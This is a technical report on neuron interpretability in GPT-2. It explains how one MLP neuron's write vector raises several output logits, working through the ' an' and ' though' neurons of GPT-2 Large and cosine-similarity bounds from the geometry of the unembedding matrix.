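# Why one neuron raises several output logits: explanations from the geometry of the unembedding matrix

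## How a neuron's activation changes the output logits

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Leading spaces and capitalization both distinguish tokens, so " an", "an", " An" and "An" are four separate entries. At every position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

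A single neuron often raises the logits of several tokens at once, and these tokens often look alike, as with the neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes " an". One explanation is the geometry of the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, which holds one vector for each token. If the vectors for " an" and " An" point in nearly the same direction, a neuron can hardly raise one token's logit without also raising the other's. Judging this explanation requires knowing exactly how a neuron's activation changes a logit.

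### From the neuron to the logit

GPT-2, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream for each position in the text. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 coordinates. The stream starts as a vector for the token at that position, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the model's components added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to split each logit into one contribution per component.

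The neurons are in the MLP layers, with 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalized stream, adds a bias, and applies the GeLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The result is a single number, the activation *a*. The neuron then adds *a* times its write vector *w* to the stream. Since *w* is a set of fixed weights, only *a* changes with the text.

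After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream by dividing it by a single number, σ, and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. In RMSNorm, which is common in newer models, σ is the root mean square of the coordinates. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, uses their standard deviation as σ, and adds a learned bias at the end. Each token's logit is then the dot product of the normalized stream and that token's vector in the unembedding matrix.

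The gain would clutter every formula from here on, but there is a standard way to get rid of it. Scaling the stream's coordinates and then taking the dot product with a token's vector gives the same number as scaling the token's vector and leaving the stream alone. So one can fold the gain into the token's vector once and for all. The result is the token's output direction, uᵢ for token *i*. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean folds in the same way, and its bias becomes a constant bᵢ that no neuron can alter. Write *r* for everything in the final stream except this neuron's contribution. The logit of token *i* is then

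zᵢ = uᵢ·(r + a w)/σ + bᵢ = uᵢ·r/σ + **a(uᵢ·w)/σ** + bᵢ

The term in bold is the neuron's direct effect on token *i*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression for whole layers and states its one condition, which is that σ must keep the value it had when the model ran. If σ can change, the logits are no longer linear in a component's output.

Only uᵢ·w, called the direct logit weight sᵢ in this report, depends on the token. The activation and σ are the same for all 50,257 tokens at a given position, so they determine how strongly the neuron acts there, while the weights alone determine the pattern across the vocabulary. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, make the same distinction between a "static score" for each token and a "dynamic coefficient"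 that varies with the input. If a neuron with a positive activation directly raises five logits, its write vector has a positive dot product with five output directions, so explaining the increases requires examining how those six vectors are related.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers. The stream has two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, the normalization is RMSNorm, and the constants bᵢ are zero. The write vector is w = (1, 1) and the activation is 2.5, so the neuron adds (2.5, 2.5). The rest of the model adds (−1.5, 4.5), so the final stream is (1, 7) and σ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. The columns headed "without" leave out the neuron's contribution but keep σ at 5.

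| Token | Output direction | Direct logit weight | Direct effect | Logit without | Logit with | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " an" | (3, 1) | 4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| " An" | (2, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| " the" | (−1, 3) | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 89.5% | 80.2% |

The neuron raises the logits of both " an" and " An", whose output directions are almost parallel. It also raises the logit of " the", whose direction is at a right angle to that of " an", because the neuron's own direction, (1, 1), lies between the two. So even in two dimensions, a neuron can raise the logits of two tokens whose output directions are not similar.

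In the last row, the logit of " the" rises by 1, but its probability falls by nine percentage points. This can happen because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The softmax gives token *i* the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*. Adding the same number *c* to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the sum by exp(c), which cancels. In the example, subtracting 2 from all three direct logit weights would leave 2, 1 and 0 without changing any probability in the table.

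Only differences between direct logit weights affect the model's predictions. For two tokens *i* and *j*, the neuron changes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities by a(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σ. Ferrando and colleagues define a version of the direct effect for this difference, while McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they measure anything. A claim that a neuron "promotes" a token needs a baseline like one of these, and either will do. A token's probability rises only if its exp(direct effect) is above the average of that quantity over the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities without the neuron. For " the", exp(direct effect) is 2.72 and the average is 3.03, so its probability falls even though its direct effect is positive. Geva and colleagues' claim that a positive score increases a token's probability is therefore too strong as stated.

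### Gated neurons and tied embeddings

Many models newer than GPT-2 use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input weight vectors instead of one, a gate vector and a linear input vector. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each, passes the gate's result through a curve much like GeLU, and multiplies the two numbers to get the activation. Llama and OLMo use a variant called SwiGLU, and Gemma uses GeGLU. The write vector has the same role as before, so the formula for the direct effect doesn't change.

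The sign of a neuron's activation determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector. GeLU never falls below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron that acts strongly always adds the vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can also have a large negative activation, which subtracts the vector. The same neuron can therefore raise a group of tokens in one text and lower the whole group in another. They also note that reversing the signs of both the linear input vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of a gated neuron's direct logit weights is uninformative on its own. The weights determine which tokens move together, but one needs the activations to tell whether those tokens rise or fall.

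Models also differ in where the output directions come from. Some use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens (tied embeddings), while others learn a separate matrix for each (untied embeddings). *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models with tied embeddings, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those with untied embeddings. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more have untied ones.

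Tying doesn't change the formula either, but it affects how we explain similar vectors. In a tied model, " an" and " An" might have similar vectors because it helps to treat them alike as inputs, and not only because they are likely next tokens in similar contexts. Lopardo and colleagues have evidence on which role shapes the vectors more. They took two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, fitted the best linear map between the matrices, and compared the vectors token by token. The tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which makes the comparison a little less clear, but a second pair of models (GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B) gave the same order, 0.637 against 0.507. They attribute the difference to larger gradients from the output side early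 in training. If so, a tied model's output directions come mostly from learning to predict tokens, with some influence from the input side.

### The direct effect and the total effect

The formula gives only the neuron's direct effect, which is the change in a logit when everything else in the model keeps its original value. A neuron in an early or middle layer also affects the logits indirectly, because it changes the residual stream that later layers read. The total effect is the change in a logit when the rest of the model can change too. A neuron at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the next token, since it can influence that prediction only through attention.

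Direct and total effects can differ greatly. McGrath and colleagues compared them in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. To measure the total effect, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the model run on. For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than the direct effect predicts, even though later layers also lost an input they rely on. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally push down the leading token pushed less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. These results are for whole layers, and a single neuron is a much smaller disturbance, so we can't assume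 the 70% figure holds for neurons. They still give good reason not to use a direct effect to predict what happens when a component is switched off.

Neurons in the last layer are easier to analyze because no later layers process their output, so they can affect the logits only directly or through σ. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) held single last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small at their average activation over 25,600 tokens of text and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six neurons with unusually large write vectors and little direct effect. The neuron in the invented example is also an exception, because it supplies much of a very short stream. Removing it and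 letting σ shrink from 5 to 3.35 raises the logit of " the" from 4 to 4.47.

### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Multiplying a write vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct logit weights for all tokens, which can be sorted into a readable list. The practice grew out of the logit lens of 2020, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Geva and colleagues did the same with single write vectors. They had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of 120 write vectors from GPT-2, and the students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept. They assigned 16% for random vectors with matching mean and spread, so even a random vector can produce a list with a recognizable theme. This could happen because some tokens have similar output directions, or because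 annotators are good at finding patterns.

Later in 2022, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, by Dar, Geva and colleagues, extended the projection to all of a transformer's weights, including attention, without running the model on any text. The paper left out LayerNorm and biases to simplify the algebra.

Researchers still use both techniques in 2026, but with more caution about early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) applies the logit lens only to a model's last ten layers, on the grounds that training never fits earlier states to the unembedding matrix. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project neuron weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For Llama, they choose middle-to-late layers because the residual stream aligns best with the unembedding matrix there. They describe a neuron as promoting the tokens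 at the top of its list and suppressing those at the bottom. Both models have gated neurons, so for write vectors these labels are correct when the activation is positive and reversed when it is negative.

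## The " an" and " though" neurons of GPT-2 Large

The question of why one neuron promotes " an", " An" and "An" together comes from a 2023 study by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, who wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on how the next word begins, but the model outputs one token at a time, so it has to pick the article before it produces that word. Miller and Neo began the work at a 48-hour hackathon on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They later extended their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, into a longer write-up that also covers other neurons.

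### Finding the neuron

Miller and Neo struggled to find any prompt for which the smallest GPT-2 ranked " an" first, so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. For the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", the model assigns " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. They included the first sentence to make an article likely, because without it the model gives higher probability to continuations such as "picked up".

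"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" first used the logit lens to track the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" from layer to layer. The difference moved toward " a" over the first 30 layers, then jumped toward " an" after the MLP of layer 31. In the comments, one author guessed that the earlier layers mostly determine that an article should come next, which favors " a" because it is the more common article.

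To test the layer's role, they used activation patching. They changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes the model prefer " a", and ran this corrupted prompt again while giving one component the activation it had on the original prompt. With each term standing for the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the score for a component is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 1 means restoring this one component brings back the whole difference, and 0 means it changes nothing. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0's MLP matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, so Miller and Neo concentrated on layer 31 and patched its neurons one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons together added nothing to the recovery.

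These percentages measure a total effect, since layers 32 to 35 can still respond to the patch. That may be why patching layer 31 recovers only half of the difference, even though the layer seems to account for almost all of it under the logit lens. One of the two authors suggested that a later MLP, perhaps layer 33, still adds to " a" in the lemon run, and that patching layer 31 wouldn't change this contribution much.

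Patching also doesn't establish the mechanism. Miller and Neo point out in a note that a neuron could get the same score by lowering the logit for " a", or by writing some other direction that a later layer converts into a higher logit for " an". The score also involves only two tokens, so it can't show whether the logit for " An" rose as well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the hackathon, wrote in his feedback on clementneo's entry that he found the patching the most convincing part and the rest weaker evidence. He suggested multiplying the neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix and looking at the most positive and most negative logits. The longer write-up reports much the same calculation, which revealed the other versions of "an".

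### The neuron on ten million tokens

A result on one prompt might not generalize. When a reader asked whether the "a" and "an" task might be the lucky survivor of many attempts, Neo answered that the patching shows the neuron's significance only for this particular prompt, which was why they had also looked at a larger dataset and at the weights. (The thread also contains the answer that this was the first task they investigated.)

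Miller and Neo used pile-10k, a dataset of about 10 million tokens of varied text, in prompts of 1,024 tokens. They grouped the token positions into narrow bands by the activation of neuron 892 and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each band. The proportion rose with the activation until " an" was always the top prediction. The trend was somewhat noisy, which they suggested might be because other parts of the model also contribute to predicting " an", or because other logits rise along with the " an" logit.

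The model ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times in the text. Miller and Neo conclude that GPT-2 Large systematically under-predicts " an", but the counts don't quite establish that. A model that gave " an" 40% and " a" 60% at every relevant position would never rank " an" first, but its probabilities could be exactly right. The counts do show that the neuron's plot is based on a fairly small number of top predictions.

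### From one token to a group

Miller and Neo then calculated the neuron's direct logit weight for every token in the vocabulary. This weight is a dot product, which they call the neuron's congruence with the token. Neuron 892 has a higher congruence with " an" than with any other token, and a much higher one than with arbitrary tokens such as " any" and " had". "An" and " An" also have high values, while "an" without the space is well below those three. In another note, Miller and Neo mention " Ancients" as a token related to " an" in this way, though the two share only their first letters.

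In their words, the neuron "basically adds the embedding" of " an" to the residual stream. If that were literally true, its effect on every other token would follow from how closely that token's output direction aligns with that of " an". But a large dot product isn't enough to establish this, because a write vector can have a large dot product with the output direction of " an" and still have a large component orthogonal to it, which could independently raise other tokens' logits.

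Neuron 1921 in layer 28 shows the grouping more clearly than the " an" neuron does. Miller and Neo found it while looking for a neuron whose activation would predict a single token almost perfectly. For each token, they took the neuron with the highest congruence and measured its lead over the second-best neuron. This search matched neuron 1921 to " though". They then plotted its activation against how often " though" was the top prediction, and the plot was much messier than the one for " an" because the neuron predicts both " though" and " however". They saw this in the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and both tokens stand out in its congruence scores.

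Some of the noise in the plot therefore comes from how predictions are counted. If the neuron is highly active and the model ranks " however" first, that counts as a failure to predict " though", although the neuron has behaved as it usually does.

The same problem ought to affect " an", and Miller and Neo say they aren't sure why its plot is cleaner. They guess that "An" and " An" are much rarer tokens, while "an" has a much lower congruence. The softmax makes this plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " An" has a probability of one in a million in the middle of a sentence. Raising its logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7, which is still far too little to make it the top prediction. But " though" and " however" are often both likely at the same point in a sentence. So a neuron can raise a whole group of logits and still appear to promote only one token in a plot of top predictions.

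### The search for one neuron per token

For a cleaner example, Miller and Neo required exclusivity in both directions. The neuron must be much more congruent with the token than any other neuron is, and much more congruent with that token than with any other. They listed the most congruent neuron for each token and the most congruent token for each neuron, kept the pairs that appeared on both lists, and ranked them by what they call mutual exclusive congruence. Writing s(n, t) for the congruence of neuron *n* with token *t*, the score is

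[s(n, t) − s(n, t′)] × [s(n, t) − s(n′, t)]

where t′ is the neuron's second-best token and n′ is the token's second-best neuron. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a neuron has a congruence of 5 with its best token and 2 with the next, and the runner-up neuron has 3 with the same token. The score is 3 × 2 = 6. If the neuron's second-best token had 4.8 instead of 2, the score would be only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

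The highest scorer in GPT-2 Large was neuron 4142 in layer 33, with the token "i". For all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. Miller and Neo are careful about what follows from this. They say they don't know whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token in general. Several less congruent neurons, or attention heads, might predict the token between them. Later layers might write the opposite direction and cancel the neuron's effect. A neuron might also raise other tokens' logits indirectly, so that its own token gains no probability. Since the first bracket penalizes any neuron that raises two tokens by similar amounts, the top five also can't tell us how common such neurons are. (The search turned up some odd tokens near the top of many neurons' lists as well, which Miller and Neo tentatively blame on the geometry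 of high-dimensional spaces.)

In another of the top five, the token "an", without a leading space, is paired with neuron 4549 in layer 34, not with neuron 892, the " an" neuron. If "an" and " an" had identical vectors in the unembedding matrix, every neuron would have the same congruence with both, and no neuron could put "an" ahead of " an". So the two vectors, even if similar, must differ enough for a single neuron to separate the tokens.

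### Similar embeddings as an explanation

One reader in the comments liked that the neurons "seem to upweight different versions of the same token", but found it curious because the versions can differ a lot in meaning. The article " an" appears in the middle of a sentence, " An" may begin a new one, and "an" without a space is usually a fragment of a longer word. Another reader noted that even " an" might not be the article, since the tokenizer might split a word like " antagonistic" after its first two letters. The reader contrasted these tokens with " though", " tho" and " however", which one neuron might less surprisingly promote together because they are close in meaning.

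A reply to this comment proposed the geometric explanation that the neuron may be congruent with several versions of the token because their embeddings are similar, which one could test by checking their cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the proposal also applies to the unembedding, apart from the gain of the final normalization.

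The reader agreed that this would be interesting and asked whether anyone had characterized GPT-2's embedding space. The answers linked to several general explorations of language model embeddings. Nobody in the thread tested the proposed explanation or calculated the cosine similarities of " an", " An", "An" and "an", and there seem to be no published figures for these tokens in GPT-2 Large.

Even the cosine similarities would have tested only whether the output directions are similar, not whether they are similar enough to account for the neuron's effect on each token. How much a given cosine can imply is a separate mathematical question.

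The reader also asked which parts of the model activate these neurons. Miller and Neo had looked at this briefly for " an". The residual stream started to align with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, and no single layer before the neuron's own was mainly responsible. The input weights have a fairly high dot product with the vector for " an", though lower than the write vector's. One of the two took this to mean that the neuron is partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which strengthens a signal for " an" already in the stream. If so, similarity between token vectors could also matter at the neuron's input. A signal for "An" in the stream would also help to activate the neuron, provided the vectors for "An" and " an" are similar.

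### Dot product or cosine similarity

Another reader questioned measuring congruence with dot products. The reader argued that the length of a neuron's write vector is somewhat arbitrary, because one can shrink the write vector and enlarge the input weights to compensate. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it might be the better measure.

One of the two replied with an extreme case in which two neurons' write vectors both point exactly along the vector for " an", but one is 100 times longer. Their cosine similarities are equal, but the longer one has 100 times the effect on the logit. Neo also justified the dot product as a measure of the neuron's effect on the logits. However, the example assumes equal activations, and the reader's rescaling would change them. Another commenter noted that a neuron with lower congruence can contribute more to its token than one with higher congruence if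 its activation is higher.

Whether the rescaling is exact depends on the activation function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to zero, so ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive *c*. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by *c* and dividing its write vector by *c* therefore doesn't change the model's output. GPT-2 uses GeLU, as the reader later acknowledged, and for GeLU the equality fails. With *c* = 2 and an input of 1, the original neuron multiplies its write vector by GeLU(1) = 0.84, while the rescaled neuron effectively multiplies it by GeLU(2)/2 = 0.98. For an input of 3, the two numbers are 2.996 and 3.000. The rescaling is thus almost exact when the neuron is strongly active but poor when it is near its threshold.

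Weight decay also limits the freedom during training. It penalizes large squared weights, so it favours input and output weights of equal length, all else being equal. But the reader pointed out that the gain of the LayerNorm before the MLP can account for some of the scale, and weight decay probably doesn't apply to it.

Neo conceded that the input weights were worth examining and suggested scaling the score by them, for example by multiplying the congruence by the average of the squared input weights. This formula overcorrects because the rescaling divides the congruence by *c* but multiplies the squared weights by *c*², so the score is still multiplied by *c*. Using the square root of the average would remove the dependence on *c*.

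Most of this dispute doesn't affect the explanation of why one neuron raises several tokens. Rescaling a write vector multiplies the neuron's congruence with every token by the same number, so the order of the tokens and the ratios between their congruences stay the same. The dispute matters for comparisons between neurons, including the second bracket of the exclusivity score. Cosine similarity would make the explanation somewhat less accurate, because it also divides by the length of each token's vector, and a token with a longer vector receives a larger change in its logit.

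### Attention heads and next-token neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, named neurons of this kind next-token neurons and studied what activates them. They scored each neuron by its highest dot product with any token's embedding and took the top 40 in each of GPT-2 Large's last five layers, where the highest-scoring neurons tend to be. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They took the dot product of every attention head's output with the neuron's input weights, and counted a head as active on a prompt if this dot product was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

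Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's prompts, often those that used the token in a particular way. One head helped activate the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("debuted at number one") and another for identification numbers ("passport number"). Different heads can therefore help activate the same neuron in different contexts, and the neuron can promote a token in more than one of its uses.

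Neo and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe when each head was active and then to predict, from the description alone, whether it would be active on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the typical description was only slightly informative, although some were very good. They also tested the heads more directly by setting single heads' outputs to zero. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had been inactive, and the difference was statistically significant. The drops were small, perhaps because other heads have the same effect or compensate when one is missing.

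The paper also found describable heads in two Pythia models, but it doesn't address the question from the comment thread. Its score keeps only the highest dot product for each neuron, so a neuron that raises " though" and " however" almost equally would count as a neuron for whichever scored slightly higher. Neo and colleagues argue that next-token neurons are likely to behave consistently across contexts, unlike polysemantic neurons, which respond to or promote several unrelated things. The score can't be used to check that because it leaves out the neuron's effects on all other tokens.

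## What similar output directions imply about a neuron's effects

The proposal from the comment thread was that neuron 892 raises " An" and "An" along with " an" because the three tokens have similar vectors. The cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors implies little about a single neuron's logit weights for them, but quite a lot about the weights of neurons on average.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

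"Correlated" can mean three things when it describes a neuron's effects on " an" and " An", and the geometry of the unembedding matrix is irrelevant to one of them.

At each position in a text, a neuron's direct effect on token *i* is a·sᵢ/σ and its direct effect on token *j* is a·sⱼ/σ. Since *a* and σ are the same for both tokens, both effects are fixed multiples of a/σ. Across positions, they are perfectly correlated if sᵢ and sⱼ have the same sign and perfectly anticorrelated if the signs differ. This holds for any pair of tokens with nonzero weights, such as " an" and " An" or " an" and " had", whatever the angle between their output directions. A plot in which two direct effects rise and fall together is therefore not evidence that the tokens' output directions are similar.

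People also use the word "correlated" when one neuron has large weights of the same sign on two tokens. In a note, Miller and Neo's *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes the " an" neuron as correlated with a group of syntactically similar tokens, though the main text mostly uses the word for the relation between a neuron's activation and the model's top prediction. Strictly speaking, two fixed weights have signs and sizes but no correlation, and the geometric explanation has to account for those signs and sizes.

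Each neuron in GPT-2 Large has one weight on " an" and one on " An", so we can compute the correlation between the two weights across many neurons to see whether neurons with a high weight on one tend to have a high weight on the other.

### The similarity term and the residual term

Take one token, *i*, as the reference. Any write vector *w* is the sum of a part that lies along uᵢ and a part at right angles to it:

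w = (sᵢ/|uᵢ|²) uᵢ + r

Here |uᵢ| is the length of uᵢ, and *r* now stands for the part of *w* orthogonal to uᵢ, not the rest of the stream as in the earlier formula. The coefficient is sᵢ/|uᵢ|² because the dot product of both sides with uᵢ must equal sᵢ. Avrahamy and colleagues remove a direction from a neuron's weights in the same way, by subtracting the part along that direction.

Taking the dot product with another token's output direction gives that token's weight:

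sⱼ = sᵢ(|uⱼ|/|uᵢ|) cos θ + uⱼ·r

where θ is the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ. The first summand is the similarity term. It is the weight token *j* would have if the neuron wrote only along uᵢ, and it depends on the ratio of the two lengths as well as on the cosine. The second summand is the residual term, the part of the weight that the similarity to token *i* leaves unexplained.

Suppose both output directions have length 1, and the neuron has a weight of 1 on " an" and 0.8 on " An". If the cosine between the directions is 0.6, the similarity term is 0.6 and the residual term is 0.2, so similarity to " an" accounts for three quarters of the weight on " An". If the cosine is 0.05, the similarity term is 0.05 and the residual term is 0.75. The neuron raises " An" equally in both cases, but in the second it does so almost entirely through a part of its write vector that has no effect on " an".

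The two-dimensional example from the start of the report contains both situations. With " an" as the reference, *r* is (−0.2, 0.6). The weight of 3 on " An" splits into a similarity term of 2.8 and a residual term of 0.2. The weight of 2 on " the" is all residual because the direction of " the" is at a right angle to that of " an".

If neuron 892 simply added the embedding of " an", as Miller and Neo put it, *r* would be zero. The residual term can also be negative. One component of a neuron's write vector might point toward " an" while another lowers the logit of " An", and the similarity term would then overstate the shared effect.

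Adding one fixed vector to every output direction adds the same amount to every logit, which changes no probability but does change the cosines and both terms of the split. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes this ambiguity by folding in the normalization weights and then subtracting the vocabulary average from every direction. The formulas hold with or without the subtraction, but the numbers can differ a lot, since GPT-2 Small's unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

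### How little one cosine guarantees

The similarity term follows from the geometry, but the residual term can be anything the write vector allows. To see how much room that leaves, divide out the lengths. Write *p* for the cosine between *w* and uᵢ, *c* for the cosine between uᵢ and uⱼ, and *q* for the cosine between *w* and uⱼ, which determines whether the neuron raises token *j*. The split becomes

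q = pc + √(1 − p²) √(1 − c²) cos γ

where γ is the angle between *r* and the part of uⱼ that is orthogonal to uᵢ. This is the spherical law of cosines, a standard result about triangles drawn on a sphere. Nothing about *p* or *c* restricts γ when there are at least three dimensions, so cos γ can take any value from −1 to 1, and *q* can lie anywhere between

pc − √((1 − p²)(1 − c²)) and pc + √((1 − p²)(1 − c²))

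Schubert (2021) derived both limits in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* to speed up similarity searches. He started from the angles, which obey the ordinary triangle inequality, and converted the result back to cosines. Some vectors reach each limit, so no tighter bound is possible from the two cosines alone.

Suppose a neuron's write vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction of " an", which has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction of " An". These cosines correspond to angles of 72.5° and 53.1°, so the angle between the write vector and " An" can be anywhere from their difference, 19.4°, to their sum, 125.7°. The neuron's cosine with " An" can therefore be anywhere from about 0.94 to −0.58. A neuron that promotes " an" could strongly suppress " An", or be far better aligned with " An" than with " an".

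A shared boost is certain only if the lower limit is above zero. For positive *p* and *c*, this means pc > √((1 − p²)(1 − c²)). Squaring both sides and cancelling p²c² leaves

p² + c² > 1

so the two squared cosines must sum to more than 1, or equivalently the two angles must sum to less than 90°. If *c* is 0.6, *p* has to exceed 0.8, which is the worked case in *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive*. (The result carries over from statistics because the correlation of two variables is the cosine between them once their means are subtracted.) If *p* is only 0.3, *c* has to exceed 0.954.

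Requiring a boost of some minimum size makes the condition stricter. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) worked out which pairs of correlations guarantee that the third reaches a chosen level. Suppose the directions of " an" and " An" have a cosine of 0.6, and we want to guarantee that a neuron's cosine with " An" is at least 0.3. The angle between *w* and the direction of " an" can then be at most 72.5° − 53.1° = 19.4°. The neuron's cosine with " an" therefore has to be at least 0.94, which means it would write almost nothing except the vector for " an".

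These are worst cases, and they show only that a neuron can raise " an" without raising " An", even though the two output directions are similar.

### If the rest of the write vector is random

To get near the lower limit, *r* has to point almost exactly away from " An", which a random vector with many dimensions is very unlikely to do. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that if the vectors point in random directions, apart from having the two given cosines, the expected third cosine is the product of those two. The residual term averages to zero because, for every *r* that raises token *j*, the reversed vector is equally probable and lowers token *j* by the same amount.

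The spread around this average is small in a model with many dimensions. With 1,280 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Large, cos γ would have a standard deviation of 1/√1279, or about 0.028. In the example with cosines of 0.3 and 0.6, the neuron's cosine with " An" would then average 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A negative value would be more than eight standard deviations below the average. A shared boost is therefore practically certain when *r* is random, even though these two cosines don't guarantee one in the worst case.

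If the tokens' output directions are instead nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.05, the expected value is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.027. The neuron would then raise the second token's logit about 71% of the time, usually by very little.

The post suggests treating a third correlation well above the product as some evidence of a further factor that all three variables share. For a neuron, this would be a component of the write vector, besides the reference token's direction, that favours the second token. One commenter cautions that the product is a good estimate only if nothing else is known about what drives the correlations. We do know something about neurons, because training shaped their write vectors according to their effect on predictions. If raising " though" and " however" in the same places improves predictions, training can put both directions into one write vector.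 Training can also make the residual term negative if distinguishing two similar tokens improves predictions. The random case is a useful baseline, but there is no reason to expect real neurons to match it.

### The correlation across neurons

Treat the write vectors of many neurons as draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much the write vectors vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. As the mean is zero, Σ is the average of w wᵀ over the neurons, where ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. The covariance of the weights on two tokens is then

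Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[(uᵢᵀw)(wᵀuⱼ)] = uᵢᵀ E[w wᵀ] uⱼ = uᵢᵀΣuⱼ

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

Corr(sᵢ, sⱼ) = uᵢᵀΣuⱼ / √(uᵢᵀΣuᵢ · uⱼᵀΣuⱼ)

If the write vectors vary equally in all directions, Σ is isotropic, a multiple of the identity matrix. The multiple cancels in the correlation, leaving uᵢ·uⱼ/(|uᵢ||uⱼ|), the cosine between the output directions. So a cosine of 0.6 between " an" and " An" implies a correlation of 0.6 between neurons' weights on them. The similarity term is then also the regression prediction of sⱼ from sᵢ, because the regression slope, the covariance divided by the variance of sᵢ, equals (|uⱼ|/|uᵢ|) cos θ. The residual terms are positive for some neurons and negative for others, but they are uncorrelated with sᵢ across the population.

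Even at a correlation of 0.6, many neurons have weights of opposite sign on the two tokens. If the weights are also normally distributed, the signs match for about 70% of neurons, compared with 52% for a cosine of 0.05. The neurons whose signs differ mostly have little effect on either token.

The random vectors that Geva and colleagues used for comparison should be close to isotropic. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 4% of the random vectors' top tokens to a semantic concept, compared with 24.9% for the real vectors. Similar output directions therefore produce few semantic groups when a neuron writes in a random direction.

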